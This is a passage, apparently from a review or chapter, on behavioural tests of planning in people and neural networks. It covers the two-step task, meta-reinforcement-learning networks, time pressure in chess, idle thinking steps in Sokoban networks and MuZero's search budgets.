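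This count uses only the previous trial. Daw and colleagues also fitted a hybrid model to each person's whole sequence of choices. It runs both kinds of learner side by side and mixes their values:

net value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (net value of A − net value of B)))

The weight w ranges from 0 for a purely model-free chooser to 1 for a purely model-based one, and β sets how reliably the chooser takes the better option. Daw and colleagues' median estimates were about 0.39 for w and 5.2 for β. If we ignore the model's other parameters, a person with those values would repeat A about 64 per cent of the time after the rare win above. With the same β, the figure would be 79 per cent for w = 0 and 37 per cent for w = 1. In this example, switching is more likely than repeating A only when w exceeds 0.71.

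### What people do

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each, with two seconds for each choice. They told participants beforehand that the transition chances were fixed and that each character favoured one of the screens, but not which one. The group showed both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat a choice, and a rare transition weakened or reversed that effect. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed a clear effect of winning, 10 showed the interaction between winning and transition type, and 7 showed both.

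The weight differs a lot between studies. Kool and colleagues gave the original task to about 200 people online and found a median weight of 0.27, with a quarter of participants at or near zero. A purely model-free account fit better than the mixture on one of their two measures, but they kept the mixture, partly because earlier studies supported it. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a mean of 0.63 for people with alcohol use disorder on a version of the task, and the weight was unrelated to the severity of their disorder. Researchers have also used the task to look for planning deficits after brain damage, as in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

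Daw and colleagues also scanned their participants. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers associate with model-free learning, followed a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions, although they had expected it to follow only model-free ones. The model-based component was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. So w reflects something that also appears in brain activity, but the mixture is evidence against two fully separate systems. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner might train the habit system, which could then store the planner's choices and carry them out without further planning. This would be a human form of amortised planning, and the resulting choices could look model-based.

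### Planning that earns nothing

A player who plans in the original task wins about as often as one who doesn't. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated both kinds of player with the best possible settings. The model-based program, which plans, won on 55.7 per cent of trials, and the model-free program, which doesn't, won on 55.8 per cent. Neither did reliably better than a program that picked at random between A and B and learned only which option to take on each screen.

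The value of A minus the value of B is (0.7 − 0.3) times the difference in value between the two screens. Kool and colleagues put the average gap between two of the drifting reward probabilities at about one sixth, so the right opening choice adds less than 0.07 to the chance of winning.

Kool and colleagues identified five causes:

- The reward probabilities are too similar.
- They drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
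- Rare transitions send the planner to the wrong screen.
- With two options on each screen, both screens usually have a reasonable one.
- A single win or loss reveals little about an option's chance of paying.

They simulated all 32 combinations of the five fixes. Any one fix alone had little effect, but all five together strengthened the link between planning and reward about 230-fold.

In the redesigned game, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet has a single alien, who gives between −4 and 5 points. A planner who has just done well on the red planet can use that knowledge with either pair, whereas a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. The median weight among players of this version was 0.48. Players with higher weights earned more (a correlation of 0.55),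 which was not reliably true in the original game (0.10).

In the redesigned game, a model-free learner also tends to repeat a success with the other pair, because a planet that gives high rewards now has usually done so for a while. Counting repeated choices therefore no longer separates the two strategies, so the experimenter has to rely on the fitted weight. When Kool and colleagues simulated players with known weights and fitted the model to their choices, the estimates correlated 0.68 with the true values.

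Kool and colleagues think the original task can still measure the balance between the two strategies. People may plan in it because planning is useful in ordinary life, or because the instructions emphasize the transitions. But a low weight doesn't show that someone is unable to plan. The problem is worse for a network trained only on reward, because the original task barely rewards learning to plan.

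### Planners that look habitual

A planner who misunderstands the task can also have a low weight. For example, the player might take the latest transition as the best guide to where a character leads. If she picks A, lands on blue and wins, she believes that A leads to blue and picks it again. If she had lost, she would have avoided A. Her choices match the model-free columns of the table exactly, although she works out the consequences every time.

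Akam and colleagues simulated a less extreme version, a model-based program that updated its estimates of the transition chances after every trial. When it updated them slowly, it behaved like an ordinary planner. When the latest transition dominated its estimates, the interaction between winning and the transition became weaker than their separate effects.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) made this argument about human participants in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They showed that purely model-based players with mistaken models of the task can appear to mix planning with habit. When they gave people fuller instructions, including a story that explained the rare transitions, choices became almost entirely model-based. They argue that much of the apparent habit in earlier studies came from participants misunderstanding the task.

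In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) began without telling participants the task's structure. At first, wins simply reinforced the choices before them. Only a minority of participants became model-based through experience, but many more did once the researchers explained how the task worked. Some choices may therefore really be model-free, at least among people who don't yet know the structure. A difference in w between two groups may also reflect what they understood, so an experimenter should ask participants where they think each character leads.

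Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that apparent habit may instead come from planning over ready-made pairs of actions, such as "A, then the left option". Someone who wins with this pair may choose the whole pair again, even when the win followed a rare transition, which makes the first choice look model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares the two accounts. The second choice can help distinguish them. A person repeating a fixed sequence should tend to repeat the left response even after landing on the other screen, while a model-free learner with separate values for each screen has no reason to.

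### Non-planners that look model-based

Akam and colleagues found the opposite error when they changed the task to make planning worthwhile. In their reduced version, common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time and each screen has one option. One screen gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-based program earned a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free one on 59.4 per cent.

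But the purely model-free program, which ignored the transitions by design, now also showed the interaction between reward and transition. This happened because of the preferences it had already formed before each trial. When the program makes the right opening choice, a common win has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a rare loss has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These are the two results after which a planner repeats its choice, and together they make up 80 per cent of trials with the right opening choice but only 20 per cent of trials with the wrong one. The program is usually right when it has a strong preference, and a strong preference tends to survive one more result. It therefore repeats its choice more often after common wins and rare losses.

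The analyst can correct for this by adding a regression term for whether the opening choice was the right one at the time. This removed the false interaction for the model-free program and reduced the interaction for the model-based one by about a third. In the original task, the false effect is so small that Akam and colleagues see no threat to the published human results.

Two other strategies still look like planning after the correction. Akam and colleagues call the simpler one reward-as-cue. Its program treats the last trial's result as a signal and learns by trial and error which option to pick after each of four results: A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. These choices match the planner's in the table, but the program makes them by a fixed rule. An analyst can detect this strategy by looking at earlier trials, which still affect a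 planner's choice but not this program's.

The other strategy infers a hidden state. It is programmed to treat the world as always being in one of two states, with either pink or blue paying well. After every result it updates the probability of each state, then follows a fixed rule of picking A if pink is probably better and B if blue is. Results from several trials back still influence its choices, and that influence fades gradually, much as it does for a planner. This strategy also won about as often as the planner.

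Akam and colleagues could tell the hidden-state program from the model-based one only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing how well each fit. They had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each program. A person typically provides about 200 trials, may mix strategies, and probably doesn't follow any of the fitted models exactly.

They consider hidden-state inference unlikely in most human studies, because participants are told how the task works and would need many reversals to discover that two conditions alternate. They are more worried about heavily trained animals, and networks get far more practice than animals or people do. They also suggest that hidden-state inference might explain why, after extra practice, people's apparently model-based choices withstand a distracting second task.

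### A network that learned without a model

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on a version of the task close to Akam's. Common transitions had a probability of 0.8. One screen led to a reward with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and on each trial these two probabilities had a 2.5 per cent chance of switching. The better first choice was therefore rewarded 74 per cent of the time and the worse one 26 per cent, so learning to choose correctly greatly increased the network's reward.

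The network had 48 memory units. At each step it received what was on the screen, its own last action and its last reward, and it produced action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted the weights over 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. This came to a million trials, roughly 5,000 times as many as each of Daw's participants had. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. They repeated the procedure with eight networks that differed only in their random starting points.

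The networks' choices were purely model-based. They tended to switch after a win that followed a rare transition, and to stay after a loss that followed one. People instead show a mixture of model-based and model-free choice. The model-free algorithm that trained the networks would, if applied directly to the task, reinforce whatever choice came before a win, even after a rare transition.

With its weights frozen, the network adapts through changes in the activity of its memory units. When it wins on the blue screen, the colour and the reward change that activity. The next trial opens with the same picture as every other trial, but the fixed weights now turn the changed activity into a preference for B. The slow algorithm that set the weights during training shaped how the activity responds to a win, so the network can now adjust quickly without running that algorithm.

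An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), reports a simple check. Removing the reward from the network's input reduced its performance to chance. The network still received the screens and its own actions as input, but it could not tell which screen was being rewarded.

The two-step task is therefore suitable only for policies that have memory and receive some information about reward. A frozen feed-forward policy that receives only the opening screen as input would show no effect of reward or transition, whatever it computes within a single pass.

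In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) obtained both human-like patterns from one recurrent system with two pathways. Training penalised complexity in one pathway, and penalised the other for departing from the simple pathway's choices. On the two-step task, the simple pathway came to behave in the model-free way and the other in the model-based way, although nobody had programmed in a habit learner or a planner. A mixed result from a network therefore need not mean that it contains two learning algorithms, since pressure to keep behaviour simple can produce the same mixture.

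### Inference about the hidden state

Wang's group recognized from the start that their result didn't establish planning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* points out that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task could make the same choices, and Wang's group suspected that their network worked this way. That representation is the belief about which screen currently gives rewards.

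The payoffs in Wang's 2018 task show how this would work. At the start of an episode, the network's estimated probability that blue is the better screen is 0.5. It then wins on blue. A win there is nine times as likely if blue is the good screen, so the estimate rises to 0.9, or 0.88 after allowing for a possible switch. A second win on blue raises it to 0.96, and a loss on blue then lowers it to 0.72. Blue is still more likely to be the better screen, so the network picks B. It can do this without representing where B leads, using only a running estimate and the rule "blue, so B", which it could learn from a million rewarded and unrewarded trials.

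A simple planner with a learning rate of 0.5 would act differently after the same three results. Its value for blue would go from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.44. Pink, still unvisited, would stay at 0.5, so the planner would pick A. The two strategies differ here because the planner learns about each screen separately, while the hidden-state program treats a win on one screen as evidence that a win on the other is less likely. But this difference depends on the learning rate. At 0.2, the planner's value for blue would end at 0.54 and it too would pick B, so the analyst needs long records and a fitted model to distinguish the two strategies.

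In the conference abstract *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) made this comparison on trained networks. Researchers can read a network's exact probability of choosing each action on every trial, which they can't do with an animal. Li and Mattar fitted four families of model: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and hidden-state. The last two fitted best overall, but only the hidden-state model gave trial-by-trial probabilities consistent with the networks' own. The networks' internal activity fell into groups by which screen had appeared and whether it had led to a reward, and positions within each group roughly matched the action probabilities. With more training, the activity moved closer to the hidden-state pattern.

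Other evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a related task in which one of two cues is rewarded and the roles occasionally reverse. At the start of each trial, the network's activity fell into two clusters, one for each cue that might be rewarded, and it jumped from one to the other straight after a reversal. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes more generally that the activity of such agents serves as a belief about which of several tasks they are facing. In two very small environments, an agent that could not run a learning algorithm performed and behaved similarly to the usual kind.

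Wang and colleagues give two results that support the model-based description. First, the influence of past trials faded gradually, as it does in rats on this task, which they take to rule out a simpler model-free mechanism. This counts against reward-as-cue, but Akam and colleagues' hidden-state program shows the same gradual fading. Second, they compared the network's errors in predicting reward with those of a planner. The planner's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's, and the distinctive part of a model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none. But Wang and colleagues had programmed the planner to track the hidden state rather than learn the value of each screen separately, so a network that tracked the same state would match its predictions whether or not it looked ahead.

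Better fitting can't show whether the networks plan, because a planner and a simple rule would choose the same actions in Wang's task. A planner could also infer the hidden state, then use the transition chances to work out the values of A and B. The difference between those values is always 0.6 times the difference between the values of the screens, so the planner would always pick A when pink is better and B when blue is better, just as the rule would. Li and Mattar's comparison shows that the networks learn about the screens by inference instead of by separate averages. It doesn't show whether they then look ahead, though a network has nothing to gain from doing so when the transitions are fixed.

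As a test of planning, the original measure produces both false positives and false negatives. Akam and colleagues' hidden-state program passes although it uses a fixed rule, and a planner that puts too much weight on the latest transition fails. Once the analyst has corrected for prior preferences, a pass does rule out a plain model-free learner. But for a recurrent network trained on the same task, this eliminates very few of the possible explanations for its behaviour.

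### Changing where the choices lead

Akam and colleagues suggest letting the transitions reverse from time to time, so that A usually leads to blue and B to pink. A win on blue then no longer always favours the same next choice. A planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust easily, but a chooser that relies on hidden states now needs four of them, one for each combination of which screen is better and which way the transitions run.

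Four combinations are a lot for a rat to discover, but not for a network with a million trials. If all four occur in training, the network can learn an action for each without ever looking ahead. Reversing the transitions for the first time at test wouldn't distinguish a planner from such a network, because a planner whose knowledge of the transitions is fixed in its weights would also fail.

The designer can instead withhold one combination from training, as with the mazes in the goal-change test. The network trains on normal transitions when either screen gives more reward, but on reversed transitions only when the pink screen does. The test then uses reversed transitions when the blue screen gives more reward.

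| Transitions | Better screen | Right choice | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | pink | A | yes |
| Normal | blue | B | yes |
| Reversed | pink | B | yes |
| Reversed | blue | A | no |

The obvious shortcuts lead to B, which is the wrong answer here. One is to pick B whenever the transitions are reversed. Another is to add up separate evidence from the transitions and the payoffs, since reversed transitions and a better blue screen each favoured B during training. To pick A, the network has to combine where each choice now leads with which screen now has the better payoff.

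The experimenter should score the network only after enough trials to reveal both the reversal and the payoffs, and should run two programs alongside it. The first, a planner, learns the transition probabilities and computes both values, so it should pick A. The second infers the hidden state but stores an action for only the three trained combinations, so it should fail. If the planner also fails, the network has probably had too few trials to reveal what changed.

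## Does more time to think improve the choice?

Planning takes time and memory, because the player has to follow several courses of action to their consequences and keep the intermediate results in mind. Looking up a stored value or repeating a habit takes little of either. Psychologists therefore hurry people, or give them something else to remember, and check whether their choices become more habitual. A planner should choose worse under these conditions and better with extra time, while a player acting from habit should choose in much the same way however long she has.

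The theories of learning described so far don't require that more time improve the choice. In their 2026 review, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe model-based control as slow and model-free control as fast, but point out that the models predict only choices. Any difference in speed comes from how a brain or a machine carries out the calculation. People may also plan before the timed choice begins. The review cites evidence that they simulate future choices when they receive a reward and while they rest between trials. A chess player can also think during her opponent's turn, so a hurried choice may draw on earlier planning.

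### A second task and a forced answer

In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto and colleagues (2013) gave people the two-step task and added a second task on some trials. Participants had to remember two digits printed in different sizes and, at the end of the trial, say which had the larger value or which had the larger print. People showed the usual mixture of model-based and model-free choice on trials without the digits, but their choices looked model-free on trials with them.

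This is what the assumption about working memory predicts, but the digits may have interfered with something other than looking ahead. To respond correctly to a rare transition, a participant has to remember which character she picked, which screen appeared and whether she won. She needs the same information if, instead of planning, she infers the hidden state and follows a fixed rule. The second task therefore separates strategies that use these details, of which planning is only one, from strategies that need only a stored value.

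Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, controlled how long participants had to respond. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols, and some practised for days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols, and everyone learned the new arrangement. In the test, a series of tones set the moment to respond, and the symbol appeared at varying intervals before it. The practised group pressed the correct new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when the symbol appeared only a few hundred milliseconds before they had to respond.

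This may explain why some studies using devaluation tests found no habits in people. The participants could have formed habits but had enough time to override them. But the experiment doesn't isolate planning. The correct answer also depended on a learned link between a symbol and a key, only a newer one, so the slower process could have been recall.

### The dispute over fast chess

Chess players disagree about how much of their skill comes from searching through possible moves and how much from recognising familiar patterns. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. He reasoned that if blitz leaves little time for search, players who are strong only because they search well should lose their advantage. Stronger players mostly kept their advantage, and blitz results accounted for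 up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, even though blitz allowed less than 5 per cent of the normal time.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) reached a different view in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*. They used a chess program to find the blunders 23 grandmasters made in slow games, rapid games, and rapid games played blindfold (without sight of the board). The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. Playing blindfold at the rapid speed didn't make their play reliably worse.

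Burns's result is compatible with Chabris and Hearst's because they measured different things. Burns compared players with each other, while Chabris and Hearst compared how well the same people play at different speeds, which is closer to the question of whether time improves a choice. Suppose three players make 2, 4 and 6 blunders per hundred moves in slow games, and 5, 7 and 9 in fast ones. Their ranking is the same at both speeds, so fast results predict slow ones perfectly, even though every player makes more blunders in fast games.

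Blitz doesn't eliminate search either. A player with five minutes for 40 moves has an average of 7.5 seconds a move. The 2026 review describes two kinds of brain activity that researchers associate with simulating future steps, one taking between 40 and 200 milliseconds a step and the other about 800. At the slower rate, 7.5 seconds is enough for nine steps, though this is only a rough guide because the measurements come from much simpler tasks than chess.

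Other experimenters have made players choose under time pressure or while counting backwards, aiming to disrupt search but not recognition. According to the review, both affected experts more than novices, as expected if experts search more. But in a four-in-a-row experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), people with longer time limits didn't play any better. They did search deeper, judging by a model fitted to their moves, but they may also have overlooked more.

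### When thinking is worth the time

Russek and colleagues (2022) used 12.5 million online chess games from Lichess to study whether people think longer in the positions where thinking helps. They estimated the benefit of planning in each position by comparing the move that the chess engine Stockfish selects after looking one ply ahead with the move it selects after a much deeper search.

If U is the chance of winning according to the deep search, then

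value of computation = U(best move after deep search) − U(best move after shallow search)

Suppose a quick look gives move A a 60 per cent chance of winning and move B 55 per cent, while a deep search gives A 50 per cent and B 65 per cent. The deep search changes the choice from A to B, and the value of computation is the difference between its estimates for the two moves, 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. If both lead to the same move, the value is zero, however difficult the position looks. Russek and colleagues found that players spent more time on positions where this value was higher, and that the relationship was stronger in better players.

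Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), then held the position fixed and varied the time. They chose two positions that many people had reached but that came too late in the game for memorised openings. One had a value of zero and the other a value of about 0.15, and they collected over 12,000 moves in each. Players started with between one and fifteen minutes on the clock.

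Players with more time on the clock thought for longer, and their thinking time rose much more steeply in the position where thinking was useful. Their moves also improved in that position, up to a point, but not in the other. Weaker players gained most. Stronger players already found good moves in the fastest games, and with more time they increasingly agreed on which move to play.

The second position makes this a better test than a simple comparison of fast and slow chess. If extra time improved play only because people make fewer slips when they aren't rushed, it should help in every position. Weaker players had room to improve in the second position, since stronger players made better moves there, but more time didn't help them. But the evidence comes from only two positions, and players choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ from those who prefer fast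 ones. The engine's one-ply choice is also only a stand-in for a person's first impression.

Long thinking times alone are weaker evidence. A person who is torn between two equally attractive moves may hesitate without calculating anything.

### What can stand in for time

A feed-forward network does the same amount of computation for every position, so any variation in its response time comes from the computer running it. Its response times therefore tell an experimenter nothing about how it chooses, and there is no use in hurrying it.

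In other systems, two quantities can take the place of time. Experimenters can give a recurrent network thinking steps, which are extra passes of computation before it must act. If a system combines a policy with a search program, they can raise or lower its budget, usually the number of simulations per move. A searchless chess network like the one Ruoss and colleagues trained has neither. Adding a search program would create a different system, and that system's improvement with a larger budget wouldn't show how the original network picks its moves.

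Mental load has no exact equivalent in a game-playing network, because no other task competes for the network's memory. The closest substitute is to erase a recurrent network's memory between steps, so that it can't continue a calculation it started earlier.

### Idle steps in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues ran the best-known test of thinking steps on their recurrent Sokoban networks. The levels are 10-by-10 grids with four boxes and four targets. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer updates a square from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. A summary of the whole board also goes to every square. In the version that repeats its layers three times per step, if f is one pass through the layers,

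new memory = f(f(f(old memory, board), board), board)

and the network chooses its action from the result. After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large feed-forward network solved 96 per cent. A plain LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory isn't laid out like the board, solved 74 per cent.

Guez and colleagues then took trained networks and replaced their first few actions with one that does nothing, so the board stayed the same while the network went on updating its memory. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, with up to ten idle steps at the start of each. The number of levels solved rose by about 5 per cent, while a plain LSTM didn't improve. The researchers concluded that their networks had learned to compute and refine a strategy over a series of identical steps, which they regard as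 an essential property of a planning algorithm.

To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a smaller network, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. Because that network couldn't carry a calculation forward, the levels it failed are a good place to look for a benefit from extra steps but a poor guide to the size of that benefit on ordinary levels. The plain LSTM is also a weak comparison, because plain LSTMs were much worse at Sokoban and a network that has learned little about how to solve a level can't gain much from extra steps. Its failure to benefit from the same idle steps does show that they don't help every recurrent network.

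Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on a network they had trained themselves. Five idle steps gave it 15 extra passes. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps of early training and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with the extra passes. The benefit became reliable only once the researchers could also read the network's future moves from its memory. Longer training could have produced both changes, so the correlation alone is modest evidence that one depends on the other.

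Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving their Sokoban-playing network six idle steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, though performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. On the levels it solved only with the six steps, the network had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. That push earns an immediate reward but can block the way for the next box. With the idle steps, the network delayed the push and solved the level.

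This resembles the result from online chess because extra computation helped when the immediately attractive move was wrong. That is more informative than a general rise in the score. A better test could sort levels by whether the attractive first push makes them unsolvable, then compare how much idle steps help in the two groups.

### A network that takes its own time

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Pacing can improve the network's expected score even though it leaves the puzzle unchanged. The network loses 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for finishing a level. Leaving aside the smaller rewards for individual boxes, a circle of four steps loses 0.4 points, so it improves the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

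Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps, before a bad push could ruin the level. If the network paces to get more computation, giving it that computation another way should make pacing unnecessary. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. In another experiment, the researchers made the network stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps following the path it would have taken after the circle.

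They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks did it, but the total number of steps spent cycling or standing still stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the networks used these steps for computation. It isn't quite conclusive, because the share of levels solved varied between about 60 and 70 per cent across these networks, and some of the cycles may be accidents.

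Pacing gives an experimenter something close to a response time for a neural network, much like the hesitation of rats at a difficult turn. It also makes the idle-step test harder to interpret, because a network that already takes the time it needs should gain less from being given more. A small gain therefore doesn't mean that extra computation is useless to the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of idle steps on medium levels appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, grew a little until about 200 million and then slowly declined. They suggest that the network was getting better at taking extra time when it needed it.

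However, the network also walks in circles after it has made a level unsolvable, and it continues until time runs out. A researcher who counted these steps as thinking time would wrongly conclude that the network thinks most about levels it can no longer solve.

### What else the extra passes could be doing

The experiments show that these networks use additional computation to improve their choices. This does not establish that they search, because several simpler processes also need more than one pass.

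The first is a warm-up effect. A recurrent network begins each level with an empty memory, and its first few choices may be poor because the memory has not yet reached its usual range of activity.

Another possibility is that information needs time to travel across the board. In the network that Bush and colleagues studied, one layer's update moves information by one square in any direction. Three layers repeated three times can move it nine squares in a single step. The area inside the outer walls is only eight squares across, so information about the walls and boxes can reach the whole board before the first move. But a signal that travels only along open squares may have to follow a winding route, and it needs four steps to cover a route of 30 squares. A network that relied on such signals would benefit from a few idle steps and then stop improving.

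The passes may also let a fixed rule run until nothing changes. Suppose that on each pass, a program closes every open square in a maze with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. This shortens each dead end by one square. If the maze has no loops, repeating the rule until nothing changes leaves only the correct route open. More passes let the program solve mazes with longer dead ends, but it never generates two routes or compares them.

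Trained networks can improve with more iterations in much the same way. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks on small mazes and found that they could solve larger ones when they ran for longer. Taufeeque and colleagues cite Knutson and colleagues (2024), who object that such networks generalise poorly and don't implement correct algorithms. Even if the objection is right, the dead-end rule shows that a system can benefit from extra passes without searching.

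Whether a settling rule counts as planning depends on what it computes. A program that starts at the goal and repeatedly labels each neighbouring square with its distance works out where each step leads without comparing complete routes, so under the definition used here it could be planning without search. The dead-end rule is harder to classify, because it removes squares based on their immediate surroundings and never represents what a move would achieve. The idle-step test gives the same result for both programs.

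Several controls would help to separate these explanations. The table lists what each explanation predicts about the size of the benefit, and about what happens if the network spends its idle steps looking at a different level before it sees the real one.

| What the extra passes do | The benefit should grow with | Idle steps spent on a different level |
|---|---|---|
| Warm up the memory | nothing in particular | still help |
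| Carry a signal along a route | the length of the route | don't help |
| Let a fixed rule settle | the longest chain of updates | don't help |
| Search one course at a time | the number of plausible alternatives | don't help |

The comparison with a different level is easy to run and would identify a warm-up. Separating the other three requires levels in which length and choice vary independently, such as long corridors with no decisions and compact puzzles with many tempting pushes.

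Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels the network solved only with more idle steps tended to have longer solutions. They also ran A*, a standard search program that repeatedly extends the most promising partial solution, and counted how many positions it examined in each level. That count did not correlate with the number of idle steps the network needed. Both findings fit a travelling signal or a settling rule better than a search that examines one course of action at a time.

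These results don't exclude every kind of search. A*'s count depends on its heuristic, and the network may use a different one. Bush and colleagues describe their network as extending several routes at once, from the boxes and from the targets. Such a parallel search might need no more steps for ten alternatives than for two. The benefit of more time would then grow with length, as it would for a travelling signal, and varying the number of alternatives wouldn't distinguish the search from the signal.

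Taufeeque and colleagues also modified the network to handle larger boards and tested it on long zig-zag corridors, which require persistence but hardly any choice. It solved every one up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how many idle steps it received. More steps should have helped if a lack of passes were the only obstacle, so something else limits the network on those boards. It may be how long the network's memory can preserve a signal, or the modification itself.

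A more decisive control would compare the trained network with a search program that has an adjustable budget and a hand-built network that only applies a settling rule, for an adjustable number of passes. The levels should include pairs of equally long routes, one of which blocks a box that has to move much later. If extra computation helps both programs in the same levels and by similar amounts, the test can't distinguish search from settling, whatever the trained network does.

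### Search budgets

Systems with an explicit search program, by contrast, certainly plan. If benefiting from extra computation is a good sign of planning, their play should improve when they get more of it.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches without being given the rules of the game. MuZero learns a model that turns the current position and a possible action into a new internal state, and predicts the immediate reward, the likely result and the next action from that state. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to explore possible continuations.

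In Go, MuZero trained with 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second. Its play kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. On the 57 Atari video games, performance rose only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at about 100 and then declined a little. MuZero already played these games well when it followed its policy without looking ahead.

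MuZero uses the same kind of search in Go and Atari, but an experimenter who varied its search budget without knowing how it worked would call it a planner in Go and probably not in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues offer two reasons for the small gain in Atari. The learned model may be less accurate there, so errors build up over longer searches. The policy may also have learned during training to make most of the choices that search would recommend, so search has little to correct.

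*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) gives evidence for the first explanation in simpler tasks. The researchers removed the policy's guidance, so MuZero's search treated all actions alike. This unguided search worked with an accurate simulator, but with MuZero's learned model it did noticeably worse at balancing a pole on a cart and failed completely in a moon-landing game and in the Atari game Breakout. The study suggests the policy also keeps the search away from situations the model predicts badly.

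A player that does plan can therefore fail to improve with a larger budget because its model is wrong. When a player does improve, the policy may be partly responsible, since it guides much of the search. Running the search with and without the policy's guidance, as this study did, separates the two contributions.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested the second explanation by removing search from different parts of MuZero's training and play. They used eight tasks, including Sokoban, a small version of Go, two Atari games and simulated robots, and scaled scores from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 per cent for the full system. A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and chose actions directly from its policy had a median score of 46.7 per cent. Searching deeper only to compute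 the targets raised the median to 68.5 per cent, and searching deeper only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7 per cent.

None of these versions searched during testing, so the improvement over the one-step version came from search during training. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning is most useful during learning, where it supplies better targets and experience.

The same study also varied how deep the search went during training. Shallow search was enough in many tasks, though not in the most difficult reasoning tasks. Even in Go, training with a two-step search produced surprisingly strong policies. A strong policy therefore need not have learned from deep search, let alone carry one out when it plays. But these results concern search during training, so they don't show that a trained player can always manage with a two-step search.

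Amortised planning therefore weakens tests based on extra computation. As the policy improves, its first choice is more often correct, so searching during play adds less. A small benefit from search may mean that the system doesn't plan, that it plans with a poor model, or that its policy already gives the planner's answer. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs positions where the policy's first choice is known to be wrong and the model is known to be accurate. Such positions are the network's counterpart to the chess position with a high value of computation.

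### A network that chooses when to simulate

In most of these experiments, the researcher decides how much computation the player receives. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) let the network control this itself. They trained it to reach a goal repeatedly in small mazes within a time limit. At each point it could either move or simulate a route. To simulate, it drew a sequence of actions from its own policy, predicted where they would lead and received the outcome as new input. Both moving and simulating used up time, so simulating helped only when it improved later moves enough to make up for the time it took.

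The network learned to simulate in some situations and to move at once in others. It tended to simulate more where people doing the same task paused longer. Both the network and people spent more time on the first move towards the goal when the goal was far away.

The researchers know that this network plans, because its simulations are built into its design and can be counted. The match with people shows that a planner that weighs the benefit of thinking against the time it takes can produce human-like response times. A player without simulations might produce some of the same pattern. Suppose it stores a value for each square, starting from 1 at the goal and falling by 10 per cent with each step away. Two steps from the goal, a move towards it leads to a square worth 0.90 and a move away leads to one worth 0.73, a difference of 0.17. Eight steps from the goal, the two values are 0.48 and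 0.39, a difference of only 0.09. A player that compares noisy stored values until one is clearly ahead would therefore also take longer when the goal is far away.

A network trained on the same mazes could provide the missing comparison if it could wait, losing the same amount of time, but received no simulated outcomes. If it waited where people pause, the pauses would not be evidence of simulation.

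## Can the depth of planning be estimated from moves?

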